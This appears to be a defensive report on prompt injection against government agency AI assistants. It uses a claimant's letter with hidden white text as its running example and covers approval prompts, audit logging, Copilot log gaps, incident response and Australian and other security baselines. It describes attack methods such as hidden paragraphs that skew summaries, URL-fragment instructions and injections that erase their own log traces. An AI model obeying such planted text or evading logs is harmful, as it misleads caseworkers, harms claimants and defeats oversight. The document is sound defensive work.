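Labels are harder to use on a typical case file than on a software project. Nearly everything in the file came from a claimant, an employer or a doctor, so the software would label it untrusted and either block useful work or keep asking for approval. The agency needs a way to mark information as trusted after checking it. For example, if a claimant's letter gives a new bank account number and a caseworker confirms it by phoning the claimant, the software could mark that number as trusted and leave the rest of the letter untrusted.

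### The summary itself

None of these designs stops text in a document from distorting the document's summary. The quarantined model has to read the letter to summarise it, so the letter's writer can influence the summary. CaMeL can label the summary as untrusted and keep it away from tools, but the caseworker will still read it. This is the most important limit for office work, where people use assistants mainly to read and write.

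An omission can be as useful to an attacker as a false statement. Suppose a claimant mentions a new job on the ninth page of an attachment, and a hidden instruction makes the assistant leave it out, so the benefit continues. If the agency later asks for the money back, the claimant can point out that the attachment declared the job.

Restricted answers reduce the problem but do not remove it. If the assistant has to answer "Does the letter report new work?" with yes or no, an injection has less room to mislead than in free text, and the assistant will at least address the question. But its answer can still be wrong. In the CV example of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an injection can make the model report more years of experience than a candidate's CV shows.

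The assistant can also show the passage that supports each statement. This helps a caseworker catch invented statements, although attackers may learn to write passages that look like support. It does not help with omissions, because there is no statement to check. It is safer to get the facts that decide a claim from a source the letter's writer cannot alter, as the payslip search does, or to have the caseworker read the letter.

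People are poor at noticing these distortions on their own. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with assistants that the researchers had manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the ranking of candidates. In another, a tampered questionnaire skewed a medical report. Each participant did three of the nine tasks and then answered a question about whether anything had seemed unusual.

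| Warning | Participants who noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

These figures are generous because they include people who were unsure. Only 2.7 percent correctly identified an attack. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants, apparently because they concentrated on the quality of the work and trusted the process behind it. Real caseworkers may do better, since they know their files and have more at stake than paid volunteers. But the researchers knew which outputs were suspicious, which gave the interrupting alert an advantage it would lack in practice.

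This is a problem for agencies that rely on a person to make the final decision. The caseworker decides the claim, but partly based on a summary that the claimant may have shaped.

### Which actions need approval

Human approval is more useful for actions, such as payments, because a person can stop them before they happen. ISM-2113 used to recommend that AI applications flag risky actions for approval, with each organisation defining which actions were risky. In September 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate strengthened the control, which now recommends that applications require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. The new wording makes it harder to justify an assistant that displays a warning and then proceeds without approval.

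The agency still has to decide which actions need human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in four other countries recommend that designers or operators make this decision, never the agent. If the model decided, an injected instruction could cause it to classify a payment as routine and skip approval. ISM-2158 also bars external content from changing approval requirements, so the list of actions should be kept in ordinary software.

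The five countries' guidance suggests classifying actions by likely impact, chance of error and reversibility. Its examples of actions that need approval include deleting critical records, resetting systems and sending data out of the network. It also suggests holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In the benefits agency, changing bank details, ending a claim and emailing anyone outside the agency would need approval. Saving a draft would not, because the caseworker can delete it.

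Beurer-Kellner et al. warn against exempting internal emails, even though these do not send data outside. An injection could make the assistant email a colleague in the caseworker's name, asking them to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. The colleague would have good reason to trust the request.

### What the approver needs to see

Many approval prompts give people too little information to make a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask only whether to allow an action, with no context. Others show the raw command, which a programmer may be able to judge but a caseworker usually cannot.

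Even an accurate description of the next action can mislead the user, because the harm may come from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the total amounts from some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

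The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
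| The same facts, arranged to explain the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, but the data were also consistent with no difference. Neither prompt worked well when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, and participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each prompt.

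The best prompt quoted the user's original restriction, named the exact file and recipient, and explained how the file came to contain the raw invoice data. Participants could open the records behind each statement. The facts came from software that recorded the agent's actions, not the agent's own account. This is essential because an injected instruction that can cause a bad action can also make the model write a reassuring explanation of it.

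If the software tracks the source of data, its approval prompts can show where each detail came from. For a change of bank details, a weak prompt would show only the new account number and an "Approve" button. A better one would show the old and new account numbers, with a note that the new one comes from a letter received on Tuesday and nobody has confirmed it with the claimant. The approval should apply only to those details, and if the account number changes afterwards, the software must require a new approval.

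An approver who reads every word of an email can still miss an attack, because an assistant could hide stolen data in characters that do not appear on the screen. Software should remove such characters before displaying the email for approval.

Hossain and colleagues also used their recording software to block actions automatically. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, and for one agent it reduced the rate of harmful actions from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. An agency can use software like this to block clear violations and ask people only about the doubtful cases.

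### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one of each person's permission prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

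In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the weakest prompt refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differed, but one likely reason is that half of the requests in the Hossain study were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. A benefits office would be more like Anthropic's test, with perhaps one malicious request in many thousands.

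Anthropic published these results to promote auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the fall in refusals over a session fits what researchers have long found with other security warnings, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

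Fatigue also leads people to turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. An agency should therefore prevent staff from turning off approval for high-impact actions, but it must also keep the number of prompts low enough for staff to tolerate the rule.

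Running code in a sandbox lets an agent carry out harmless commands without asking for approval each time. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts in its coding agent by 84 percent, although skipping those prompts is safe only if the sandbox has no gaps. Users can also approve a whole plan instead of each step, and they seem to take plans more seriously: Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will reflect the plan's quality, not its safety. Plan approval works best with a design like CaMeL, in which the plan cannot change after the user has approved it.

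Suppose a caseworker handles 40 letters a day and the assistant requests approval three times per letter. The caseworker then has 120 requests to review each day, almost all of them harmless. If the agency requires approval only for changes to bank details and emails to new addresses, there might be three or four requests a day, and the caseworker has time to telephone the claimant about each one. An assistant that only summarises letters needs no payment or email tools, so it has no actions for the caseworker to approve.

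## Logging, detection and incident response

An injection that gets past the filters and approval prompts may go unnoticed for weeks, until somebody looks for payslips that never arrived. The agency's ordinary access log will then be little help in working out what happened, because it records only which account opened which file, when, and whether the system allowed it. In the benefits-letter example, the log would show that the caseworker opened the claimant's letter and that the assistant, acting for the caseworker, searched the claimant's file. Both had permission, and the entries would be the same if the letter had contained no hidden paragraph.

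Security teams usually look for an account doing something unusual, such as logging in from another country or trying to open forbidden files. To detect an injection, they also need the text that caused each action, which an access log does not contain.

### What the log has to contain

In ISM-2159, added in September 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends centrally logging all tool invocations, external requests and outputs generated by agentic AI applications, in enough detail to support an investigation. Those logs would show what the assistant did, but to explain why, an investigator also needs to know what the model had read. David C suggests that developers may need to log the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. In their May guidance on agents, the Directorate and its foreign partners recommend recording what information the tools retrieved, and monitoring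 user prompts and the agent's use of memory.

| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it | Does ISM-2159 name it? |
|---|---|---|
| The request, with the identities of the user and the agent | What the caseworker asked for | No |
| Every document, memory note and tool result the model read, with its source | Whose text could have affected the output | No |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and whether software allowed it | What the assistant did or tried to do | Yes |
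| Each approval, with the details on the screen at the time | What the approver knew | No |
| The answer, including any links and images | What the caseworker relied on, and whether data could have leaked | Yes |
| The versions of the model, system prompt, filters and tools | How to repeat the event | No |

An agency that logged only the items the control names would appear to comply but might be unable to explain a false summary, although an agency could argue that "sufficient detail" covers the whole table. Like ISM-2158, the control also does not cover a chat tool that summarises an uploaded letter.

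The log should include the letter's extracted text as well as the PDF, because only the extracted text shows the white paragraph. An agent that takes ten steps may send the letter to the model ten times, and a simple log would keep ten copies. To save space, software can store the text once and record its hash at each step.

The five countries' agencies recommend keeping agents in an environment where they cannot write to the logs, since an injected instruction could otherwise lead an agent to erase the evidence. They also recommend monitoring the agent's internal reasoning. The reasoning can provide useful leads, but the model writes it after reading the attacker's text, so investigators should check it against the tool calls.

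### Reconstructing the benefits letter

Suppose a caseworker approves a claim, and six weeks later a reviewer discovers that the file contains no payslips. An investigator with a complete log could trace the error.

1. The investigator searches for the claim number and finds the session. The caseworker made an ordinary request for a summary and a payslip check.
2. The log shows that the model read the letter, which came from outside the agency, and the result of a search for payslips in the case file.
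3. The search found nothing, but the answer lists the payslips as received. Either something in the letter misled the model or the model made a mistake.
4. The investigator compares the letter's extracted text with a picture of the page, and finds a paragraph that appears only in the text.
5. Using the same versions of the model and system prompt, the investigator runs the request 20 times with the paragraph and 20 times without it. If 13 of the first 20 summaries list the payslips as received and none of the others do, the paragraph is almost certainly the cause.

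A single repeat would not be enough, because outputs vary. If the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model, the investigator cannot do the last step, but the first four still provide good evidence. That evidence does not prove that the claimant wrote the paragraph, since somebody else may have sent the letter.

### What Copilot's log contains, and what it has missed

Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log contains much of this information. According to Microsoft's documentation, a record can include the user, the time, the files and emails that Copilot accessed, the plugins and the model's version. It also flags any source in which Microsoft's software detected an injection. A source without a flag may still contain one, since the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier. The record includes only ID numbers for the prompt and the response, so investigators have to find the text in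 separate Microsoft tools.

Microsoft keeps logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days, and only if the customer turns on a paid feature. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system monitoring* (2025) recommends keeping event logs searchable for at least 12 months (ISM-1988), so an Australian agency following this advice would need to export these logs before they expire.

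Copilot's log has also been incomplete. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this just by asking Copilot not to link to the file. There was no second record of the access, because Microsoft logs it as a Copilot interaction and not as the user opening the file.

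Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025 and rated it "important", but did not give it a public vulnerability number and told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. It first explained that customers did not have to do anything, and later that the flaw was not "critical". But the fix does not restore missing records, and a customer who does not know about the gap may treat a missing entry as proof that nobody read a file.

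The security researcher Michael Bargury had already described the problem at a conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. The UK government's Copilot trial ran from September to December that year, so its logs may be incomplete. EchoLeak included an instruction never to refer to the attacker's email, similar to the request that emptied the log. Korman tested user requests, not injections, but an injection might have been able to hide its traces in the same way.

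Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, was not logging four kinds of administrative change. These included removing an agent's login requirement and turning off its detailed conversation log. Someone with editing rights could have made both changes, published the agent and extracted its data anonymously, leaving no record of the changes or the conversation.

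Microsoft repaired the logging by early October, but in November Datadog found that two of the four changes were again missing from the log. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog has a commercial interest because it sells log monitoring, but an agency can check Datadog's findings by changing each setting on a test agent and looking for the log entry a day later.

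### Early signs of an attack

David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Other signals come from comparing what the assistant did with what the user requested.

| Signal | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses several tool calls in one session | An injection is directing the agent to files outside its task | Someone set a permission incorrectly |
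| The assistant searches for something unrelated to the request | An injection is making it look for valuable data | The request was vague |
| One outsider's email appears in many unrelated sessions | The sender wrote it to match many questions, as in EchoLeak | It is a newsletter on many subjects |
| The answer contradicts a tool result | A document has distorted the summary | The model made a mistake |

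The white paragraph in the claimant's letter might trigger only the last of these signals. A claimant who had practised on a similar commercial product might succeed on the first attempt. Software can check for contradictions when the facts are in a fixed form, such as the number of payslips registered in a case file, but it cannot easily do so for a summary of a medical report.

Microsoft's *Detecting and analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (March 2026) sets out a five-step playbook: find out which AI tools staff use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate, and keep reviewing the controls. In its example, a finance analyst clicks a link to a genuine news site and asks an unapproved AI tool to summarise the article. An attacker has added instructions to the web address after a # symbol. The browser does not send that part to the website, but the AI tool includes the full address in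 its prompt, and the instructions bias the summary.

The website's log would therefore show an ordinary visit, and only a record of the model's input would contain the hidden instructions. Microsoft sensibly suggests using its products to compare AI activity with web addresses and file access. It also claims that, with filters and guardrails, hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries". This is much too optimistic, because adaptive attacks have often beaten such defences.

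In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced a second playbook, in which investigators first establish who used the assistant and when, then what it accessed, and only then interpret the alerts. TechInformed reports that under the playbook a jailbreak flag counts as a possible attack, not a confirmed one, and more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour are worth checking. A threshold like this might catch an injection that collects hundreds of files, but an injection that falsifies one summary would produce very few events. Investigators following the playbook also look for agents that people can use without logging in, because those agents' actions are hard to trace to anyone.

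ISM-2117 recommends using suitable AI models to help detect security events, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. A model that reads prompt logs for this purpose will also read any injections in them, and could follow an instruction to report that nothing is wrong. It should therefore have no tools that can change or delete anything, and ordinary software should separately count signals such as refused tool calls.

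### Keeping prompts and deleting them

A full log helps investigators, but it also collects claimants' medical and financial details in one place. ISM-2123, which dates from June 2026, recommends securely deleting a chat session's prompts and outputs when someone removes the session from an AI application. IDM notes that copies may remain in logs, indexes and backups, and that agencies will have to reconcile the control with their recordkeeping duties. If an agency applies the control to every copy, a caseworker who deletes old chats could also delete the evidence of a prompt injection.

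Public-records law can require agencies to keep and disclose the prompts they log. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires staff to disclose prompts used for public business in response to freedom-of-information requests. System owners must keep prompts that count as government records retrievable. The same memo directs staff to collect as little data as possible. *AI Prompts used in Regulatory systems mapping report* (2026), from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, is a response to an official information request about prompts, so agencies should expect people to ask for them.

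ISM-2123 applies only when someone removes a session, so an agency can avoid much of the conflict by controlling who may do that and when. It could prevent staff from deleting chats, have software remove them after a fixed period, and suspend removal whenever it suspects an incident. The period should be long enough for mistakes to be found. If the agency reviews claims every six months, deleting prompts after 30 days would destroy most of the evidence before the review.

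Document numbers, hashes and version numbers reveal much less than full prompts, so the agency can keep them longer. The claimant's letter stays in the case file anyway, and the logged hash can confirm that it is the one the model read. If a caseworker relied on a summary, the agency should save it with the decision. Only a few investigators should be able to open the stored prompts, and the system should record each time they do.

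Each saved memory should include a record of its source, because a poisoned memory could outlast the chat that shows where it came from. The University of Iowa (2026), for example, announced a policy of deleting chats six months after their last use but keeping saved memories until the user deletes them.

### Responding to an incident

The five countries' guidance recommends that organisations develop and test procedures for responding to a compromised agent. An ordinary incident plan may omit several steps needed to respond to a compromised assistant.

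1. Suspend the deletion of chats and logs, and save the suspicious document somewhere the assistant cannot search. Responders should coordinate on a separate, trusted system, as ISM-1731 recommends. If they quote the injection in ordinary email, the assistant may retrieve it again.
2. Turn off the assistant's sending and editing tools, pause scheduled agents, and revoke the affected connectors, sessions and tokens. The agent register should show which accounts and credentials to check.
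3. Remove the document and any copies from mailboxes, shared folders and search indexes, and erase the memory notes that came from it.
4. Search the log for every session that read the document, and for every session that read a note or summary based on it.
5. Review the decisions and actions that followed, and reverse them where possible.
6. Notify the people whose data leaked, the staff who relied on false answers, and the vendor, whose other customers may be vulnerable to the same attack.

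The fourth step can greatly increase the number of sessions an agency has to review. Suppose the assistant read the letter in three sessions and, in one of them, saved a false note to a memory that the whole office shares. If 60 other sessions later loaded the note, the agency has to review 63 sessions instead of three.

The log also affects how many people the agency has to notify. An assistant using the caseworker's permissions could have opened any of 40,000 files. If a complete log shows that it opened only one, the agency can concentrate on warning that claimant. If the log has gaps like Copilot's, the agency cannot rule out that the assistant opened some of the other 39,999 files.

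After an ordinary intrusion, the agency tries to remove the attacker from its systems. The Australian Signals Directorate used to advise capturing all network traffic for at least seven days afterwards, but since September 2026 it has advised enhanced monitoring until there is good evidence that the attacker has gone (ISM-1213). Someone who sends a malicious letter, however, never needed access to the agency's systems and can send another the next day. The agency should therefore keep looking for reworded versions of the attack. It can also search older logs for them during the threat hunts that ISM-2153 recommends at least every three months.

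## What government security baselines require, and what audits have checked

A government may require its agencies to restrict their assistants' permissions and keep full logs, and an auditor may check whether they have done so. At present, the most binding rules, including the US directive on patching and the compulsory parts of Australia's Essential Eight, deal with software flaws and ordinary intrusions. The documents that address prompt injection are mostly recommendations.

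### What binds an Australian agency

Australian federal entities must follow the Protective Security Policy Framework, which the Department of Home Affairs issues. iTnews reports that the framework requires Maturity Level Two of the Essential Eight, on a scale from zero to three, for patching and hardening applications. A mandatory 2026 advisory on frontier AI also directs entities to the recommendations in the Essential Eight and the Information Security Manual (ISM).

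The ISM gives agencies more freedom. Each system's owner selects and tailors its controls in consultation with an authorising officer, the official who decides whether the system may operate. An agency could decide that ISM-2158, the control on untrusted external content, does not apply to its assistant, and the authorising officer could accept the risk. Some freedom is reasonable in a manual that covers topics as different as fax machines and cryptography, but it means that an agency can in principle follow the ISM without adopting ISM-2158, its main control on prompt injection.

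An agency that buys a finished product has another reason to skip these controls. The Australian Signals Directorate put ISM-2156 to ISM-2159, which cover agents' tools, permissions, external content and logs, in its guidelines for software development. A department that subscribes to Microsoft 365 Copilot may reasonably argue that these four do not apply to it because it did not develop the product. The rule on human approval for high-impact actions (ISM-2113) is in the guidelines for system hardening, so it is harder to treat as the vendor's responsibility.

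Two of the manual's broader principles, included in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual March 2026 changes* (2026), help to close this gap. GOV-09 recommends documenting which security responsibilities belong to the organisation and which to its suppliers, and GOV-11 recommends that someone independently verify suppliers' security practices or otherwise assess the risk. Following these principles, the benefits agency would get the vendor's evidence on ISM-2158 before connecting the assistant to case files.

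### A year of changes to the ISM

The manual's AI controls grew quickly between September 2025 and September 2026, but most of the additions did not deal with injection directly.

| Edition | Main changes for AI | Effect on injection |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Perplexity checks extended from LLM applications to all generative AI (ISM-1924) | Covers users' prompts, but not documents |
| December 2025 | Usage policies, model documentation, rate limits, finer permissions and output filters added, and the OWASP control withdrawn | Limits some of the damage |
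| March 2026 | Boards made accountable for AI (GOV-08), and consent required before training on an organisation's data (ISM-2103) | Little |
| June 2026 | AI models used in threat detection and security testing, and deleted chats securely erased | Might help to find attacks, but could also destroy evidence |
| September 2026 | Identities, a register, task permissions and logging for agents, and ISM-2158 | Deals with injected text directly |

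The withdrawn control, ISM-1923, recommended that developers of LLM applications mitigate the "OWASP Top 10", a list of security risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Prompt injection is first on that list. The Australian Signals Directorate gave no reason for the withdrawal in its December notes. It seems to have replaced a general reference to the list with specific controls, since several of the new controls' headings, such as "excessive agency" and "unbounded consumption", match entries on the list.

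The change was mostly an improvement. A requirement to mitigate the top ten risks is very hard to assess, because nobody can say when a developer has done enough, and OWASP can change the list without consulting the Australian government. An assessor can much more easily check whether an application limits the number of queries (ISM-2090) or has documents describing its model's security risks (ISM-2084).

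However, the December edition added no specific control for prompt injection, the first item on the list. ISM-1924 remained, but it covers only what users type. ISM-2158 followed nine months later, and during those months the manual no longer pointed developers to the list.

Some of the December controls help against prompt injection without mentioning it. ISM-2085 recommends that applications not reveal a model's exact confidence scores. Hiding a filter's score would slow an attacker who uses it to refine each attempt, but a claimant could still tell whether an attempt worked by checking whether the benefit was paid.

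The March edition also covered agents that staff bring in themselves. ISM-2095 prohibits people who use their own phones or computers for sensitive government data from giving unapproved AI agents access to that data. Otherwise, an agent on a caseworker's personal laptop could read the claimant's letter without any of the safeguards in the agency's own assistant.

The ISM's testing requirements are less specific than its other controls. ISM-2118, which covers six-monthly security tests, does not name the attacks to include. An agency could record a test as complete even if the tester examined only the assistant's servers, login page and connectors, and never gave the model a hostile document. Since June, ISM-2119 has recommended using "suitable" AI models to help with these tests. Ghaith Kayed, a technology manager writing in IDM, points out that organisations must decide for themselves what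 makes a model suitable, and that the ISM is not intended to be a complete framework for AI assurance.

### A good Essential Eight score without an injection test

Kayed reports that the new AI controls in the June edition are marked as not applicable to the Essential Eight maturity model. Agencies can use the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual Essential Eight Maturity Level Three Baseline* (2026), a machine-readable list of controls, to check this for the highest maturity level. The September controls are newer than that list, so agencies should check them when a new version of it appears.

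The content of the eight strategies points the same way. None of them covers what a model reads or how it responds.

Even an Essential Eight assessment based on the best evidence would not test an assistant for prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* defines four levels of evidence quality. The best evidence comes from simulating the activity that a control should stop, and the worst is a policy or a verbal assurance. At the benefits agency, an assessor might try to run an unapproved program on a caseworker's computer and find that it is blocked, then confirm that the PDF viewer is up to date, that macros from the internet do not run and that the agency can restore its backups. The agency would deserve a high score, but nobody would have given the assistant a letter with a paragraph hidden in white text, because none of the eight strategies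 calls for that test.

The Essential Eight predates these assistants, so it would be unfair to call this a defect in it. But a minister or board that sees "Maturity Level Two" may wrongly take it as a summary of all the agency's security, including the assistant that staff started using last year. An agency should therefore report its prompt-injection test results beside the score, and say so if it has none.

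### ASD Essentials

The framework that will replace the Essential Eight has no single score. *ASD Essentials*, the Australian Signals Directorate's launch announcement of 15 October 2026, lists three chapters. One covers enterprise IT and is the successor to the Essential Eight. Another covers operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The third is for organisations whose technology comes entirely from online software and platforms.

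Each chapter has principles that describe outcomes, actions that describe how to achieve them, and domains that group business functions and assets with similar risks (Information Age, 2026). According to the IT company Epic IT, the enterprise chapter has eight domains, and assessors rate each action as not assessed, not effective, partially effective or fully effective.

These ratings suit prompt injection much better than a maturity level does, because an assessor could record a filter that stops four attacks in five as partially effective. iTnews reports that organisations must support their ratings with evidence such as independent testing and simulated exercises. One such exercise would be to send letters containing prompt injections through an assistant.

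The Essentials have no chapter on AI. In June, Chris Horlyck of the Australian Signals Directorate told iTnews that agentic AI might get one, partly because of prompt injection. At the launch, the directorate instead listed a separate publication, *AI considerations within the Essentials*, among its overviews. Assessors use the directorate's assessment guide to measure how well an organisation has implemented a chapter. An agency could therefore read the AI publication carefully and still receive no rating for its assistant, unless an assessor decides that the assistant belongs in one of the enterprise or cloud domains.

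Many agencies' assistants will also not fit any single chapter. For example, a benefits agency might run its own network but rent its assistant as an online service. The cloud chapter describes fully cloud-based organisations, so the agency would probably start with the enterprise chapter, although much of the assistant's security depends on the vendor.

The framework's order of work puts identity services and internet-facing network devices ahead of business systems and staff laptops. An agency that includes agents' accounts in its identity work could restrict their permissions early. If the agency treats the assistant as another business system, it may not secure the assistant for some time.

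Government agencies will be assessed against both the Essential Eight and ASD Essentials in 2027. No date has been set for ASD Essentials to become mandatory, and organisations must meet their existing obligations until regulators tell them otherwise. In June, Horlyck expected to start phasing out the Essential Eight in about 12 months and to retire it in 24. During that period, an agency with a limited budget has a strong incentive to spend it on the Essential Eight, which is already compulsory but does not test for prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate counts earlier work towards ASD Essentials, but it warns organisations to check their old controls against the new requirements before assuming they are equivalent.

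The new approach also depends heavily on the assessors. Prins Ralston, who runs the Australian Computer Society, told Information Age that boards could receive reports full of "fully effective" ratings "that nobody can stand behind". The society publishes Information Age and represents IT professionals, so it has an interest in stricter certification. His concern is still valid for AI assistants, because an assessor who knows networks well but not language models might try one published injection, see the model refuse it, and rate the defence fully effective.

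### The five-country guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May 2026 guidance cited earlier on permissions and logging, covers injection more fully than any of the compulsory rules. Six agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, with separate advice for developers, vendors and operators. It has no legal force of its own and sets up no system for assessing compliance.

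Its most restrictive advice, in the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since an organisation may be able to simplify or abolish the process. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice about low-risk tasks.

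An agent that handles claimants' letters fails both parts of this test. The letters contain medical and financial details, and a wrong payment can leave someone unable to pay their rent. Taken literally, the advice would also rule out most agents with access to a staff mailbox, because almost any government mailbox contains personal information. It would not rule out a chat tool that only summarises letters, even though its summaries could be false.

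Other parts of the guidance are hard to reconcile with this advice. The six agencies note that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would rarely take. The most sensible reading is that low-risk work should be the default, and an agency that goes further needs strong evidence that its safeguards work. The guidance supports this reading by recommending that organisations start agents with little access and expand it only after continued evaluation.

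The six agencies also advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. This makes sense for patching, identity and incident response, because an assistant is still an IT system. It works less well when the framework is the Essential Eight, because prompt injection does not fit any of its eight strategies. The guidance acknowledges that standards for agents are immature and that rules designed for people do not always work for autonomous software.

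Japan's guideline of March 2026 leaves agents out, so a Japanese agency has to look elsewhere for advice on them.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and Europe

US federal agencies choose their security controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, each of which would select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to one kind of system. The proposal included overlays for generative AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The approach is promising because federal assessors already know the catalogue. An overlay could specify, for example, how an existing control on checking input applies to a letter that a model will read.

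IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that NIST's cyber security centre also published a concept paper in February 2026 on how agents identify themselves and what they may do. David Soto, the security chief of Trellix, described the government's efforts on agents as "barely starting" and wanted existing rules amended to explain how they apply to agents. Trellix sells security products, but his proposal would burden agencies less than separate rules for AI.

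Cloud assistants also need authorisation through FedRAMP, which saves each agency from examining the vendor's servers itself. But each agency decides which mailboxes and case files to connect, so two agencies with the same authorised assistant can face very different losses from the same injection. Authorisation therefore cannot replace testing the agency's own installation.

The United Kingdom published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. The code lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Under the code, developers should test their systems before release. ETSI, a European standards body, later based its standard EN 304 223 on the code. A government department can give these documents more force by writing them into a contract. It should add its own limit on the attack success rate, because a supplier could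 meet the testing requirement even if many attacks succeeded.

| Baseline | Who has to follow it | What it does about injection | How compliance is assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential Eight | Australian federal entities | Nothing directly | Assessors give a maturity level from zero to three |
| Information Security Manual | Australian federal entities, which can tailor the controls | ISM-2158 covers external content that agents retrieve | Assessors examine the selected controls |
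| ASD Essentials | Nobody is compelled yet | A separate publication covers AI | Assessors rate effectiveness area by area |
| US directive on patching | Federal civilian agencies | Nothing, unless a patchable flaw is involved | Agencies have deadlines for fixing flaws |
| Five-country guidance | Nobody | Recommends filters, restricted tools and human approval | No assessment scheme |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | The code names indirect injection as a risk | Depends on the contract or law |

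### The Queensland audit of QChat

Public auditors can examine more than a baseline requires. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence*, tabled on 24 September 2025, covers QChat, a generative AI assistant much like the one in the benefits-letter example. The Queensland Government built QChat for its employees, who use it for tasks such as summarising documents, drafting communications and analysing policy.

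The Department of Customer Services, Open Data and Small and Family Business develops and maintains QChat, and other agencies subscribe to it. The auditors examined this department's policies on AI ethics and how the Department of Transport and Main Roads managed two AI systems, QChat and a network of roadside cameras. They looked at broader IT controls only where they related to ethical risks.

| QChat, 23 February 2024 to 30 June 2025 | All agencies | Transport and Main Roads |
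|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations | 383,000 | 72,000 |
| Active users in total | 18,950 | 3,020 |
| Users per day | 715 | 135 |

The auditors concluded that the transport department lacked adequate safeguards for QChat's ethical risks. It had no governance arrangements for the system and had not done a full ethical risk assessment. It had assessed information security in August 2024 but had not carried out all the measures the assessment recommended, including staff training and procedures for privacy and security breaches. The department had introduced a training course, but few staff took it.

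It also had a dashboard that summarised how staff used QChat, but did not use it to look for risks. The customer services department held separate data on content safety, such as possible misuse, but had not yet shared it with the agencies whose staff used the system.

Microsoft had built safety measures into QChat's model, and the customer services department added "safety prompts" to block harmful content and other instructions to keep answers relevant and suitable in tone. Each agency could also add its own prompts, for example to supply current information about its structure, but the transport department had added none. The auditors reasonably recommended these prompts to make answers more accurate, but an instruction to the model is a weak defence against an attacker who is also writing instructions to it.

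The published report describes no injection test by the auditors. The customer services department regularly tests QChat's security, but the report does not specify whether this includes injection. The auditors noted that experts had bypassed safeguards with specially written prompts, and concluded that agencies needed to monitor use and train their staff.

Those remedies suit the risks that the auditors listed for QChat: staff asking unethical questions, staff uploading protected information, the assistant giving wrong answers, and staff misusing those answers in decisions. None of the four involves an outsider who plants text in a document. A caseworker who uploads a claimant's letter containing a hidden paragraph has followed the rules, and a dashboard would probably show an ordinary request for a summary. Training staff to check important facts in the original would help, but they still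 could not see white text on a white page.

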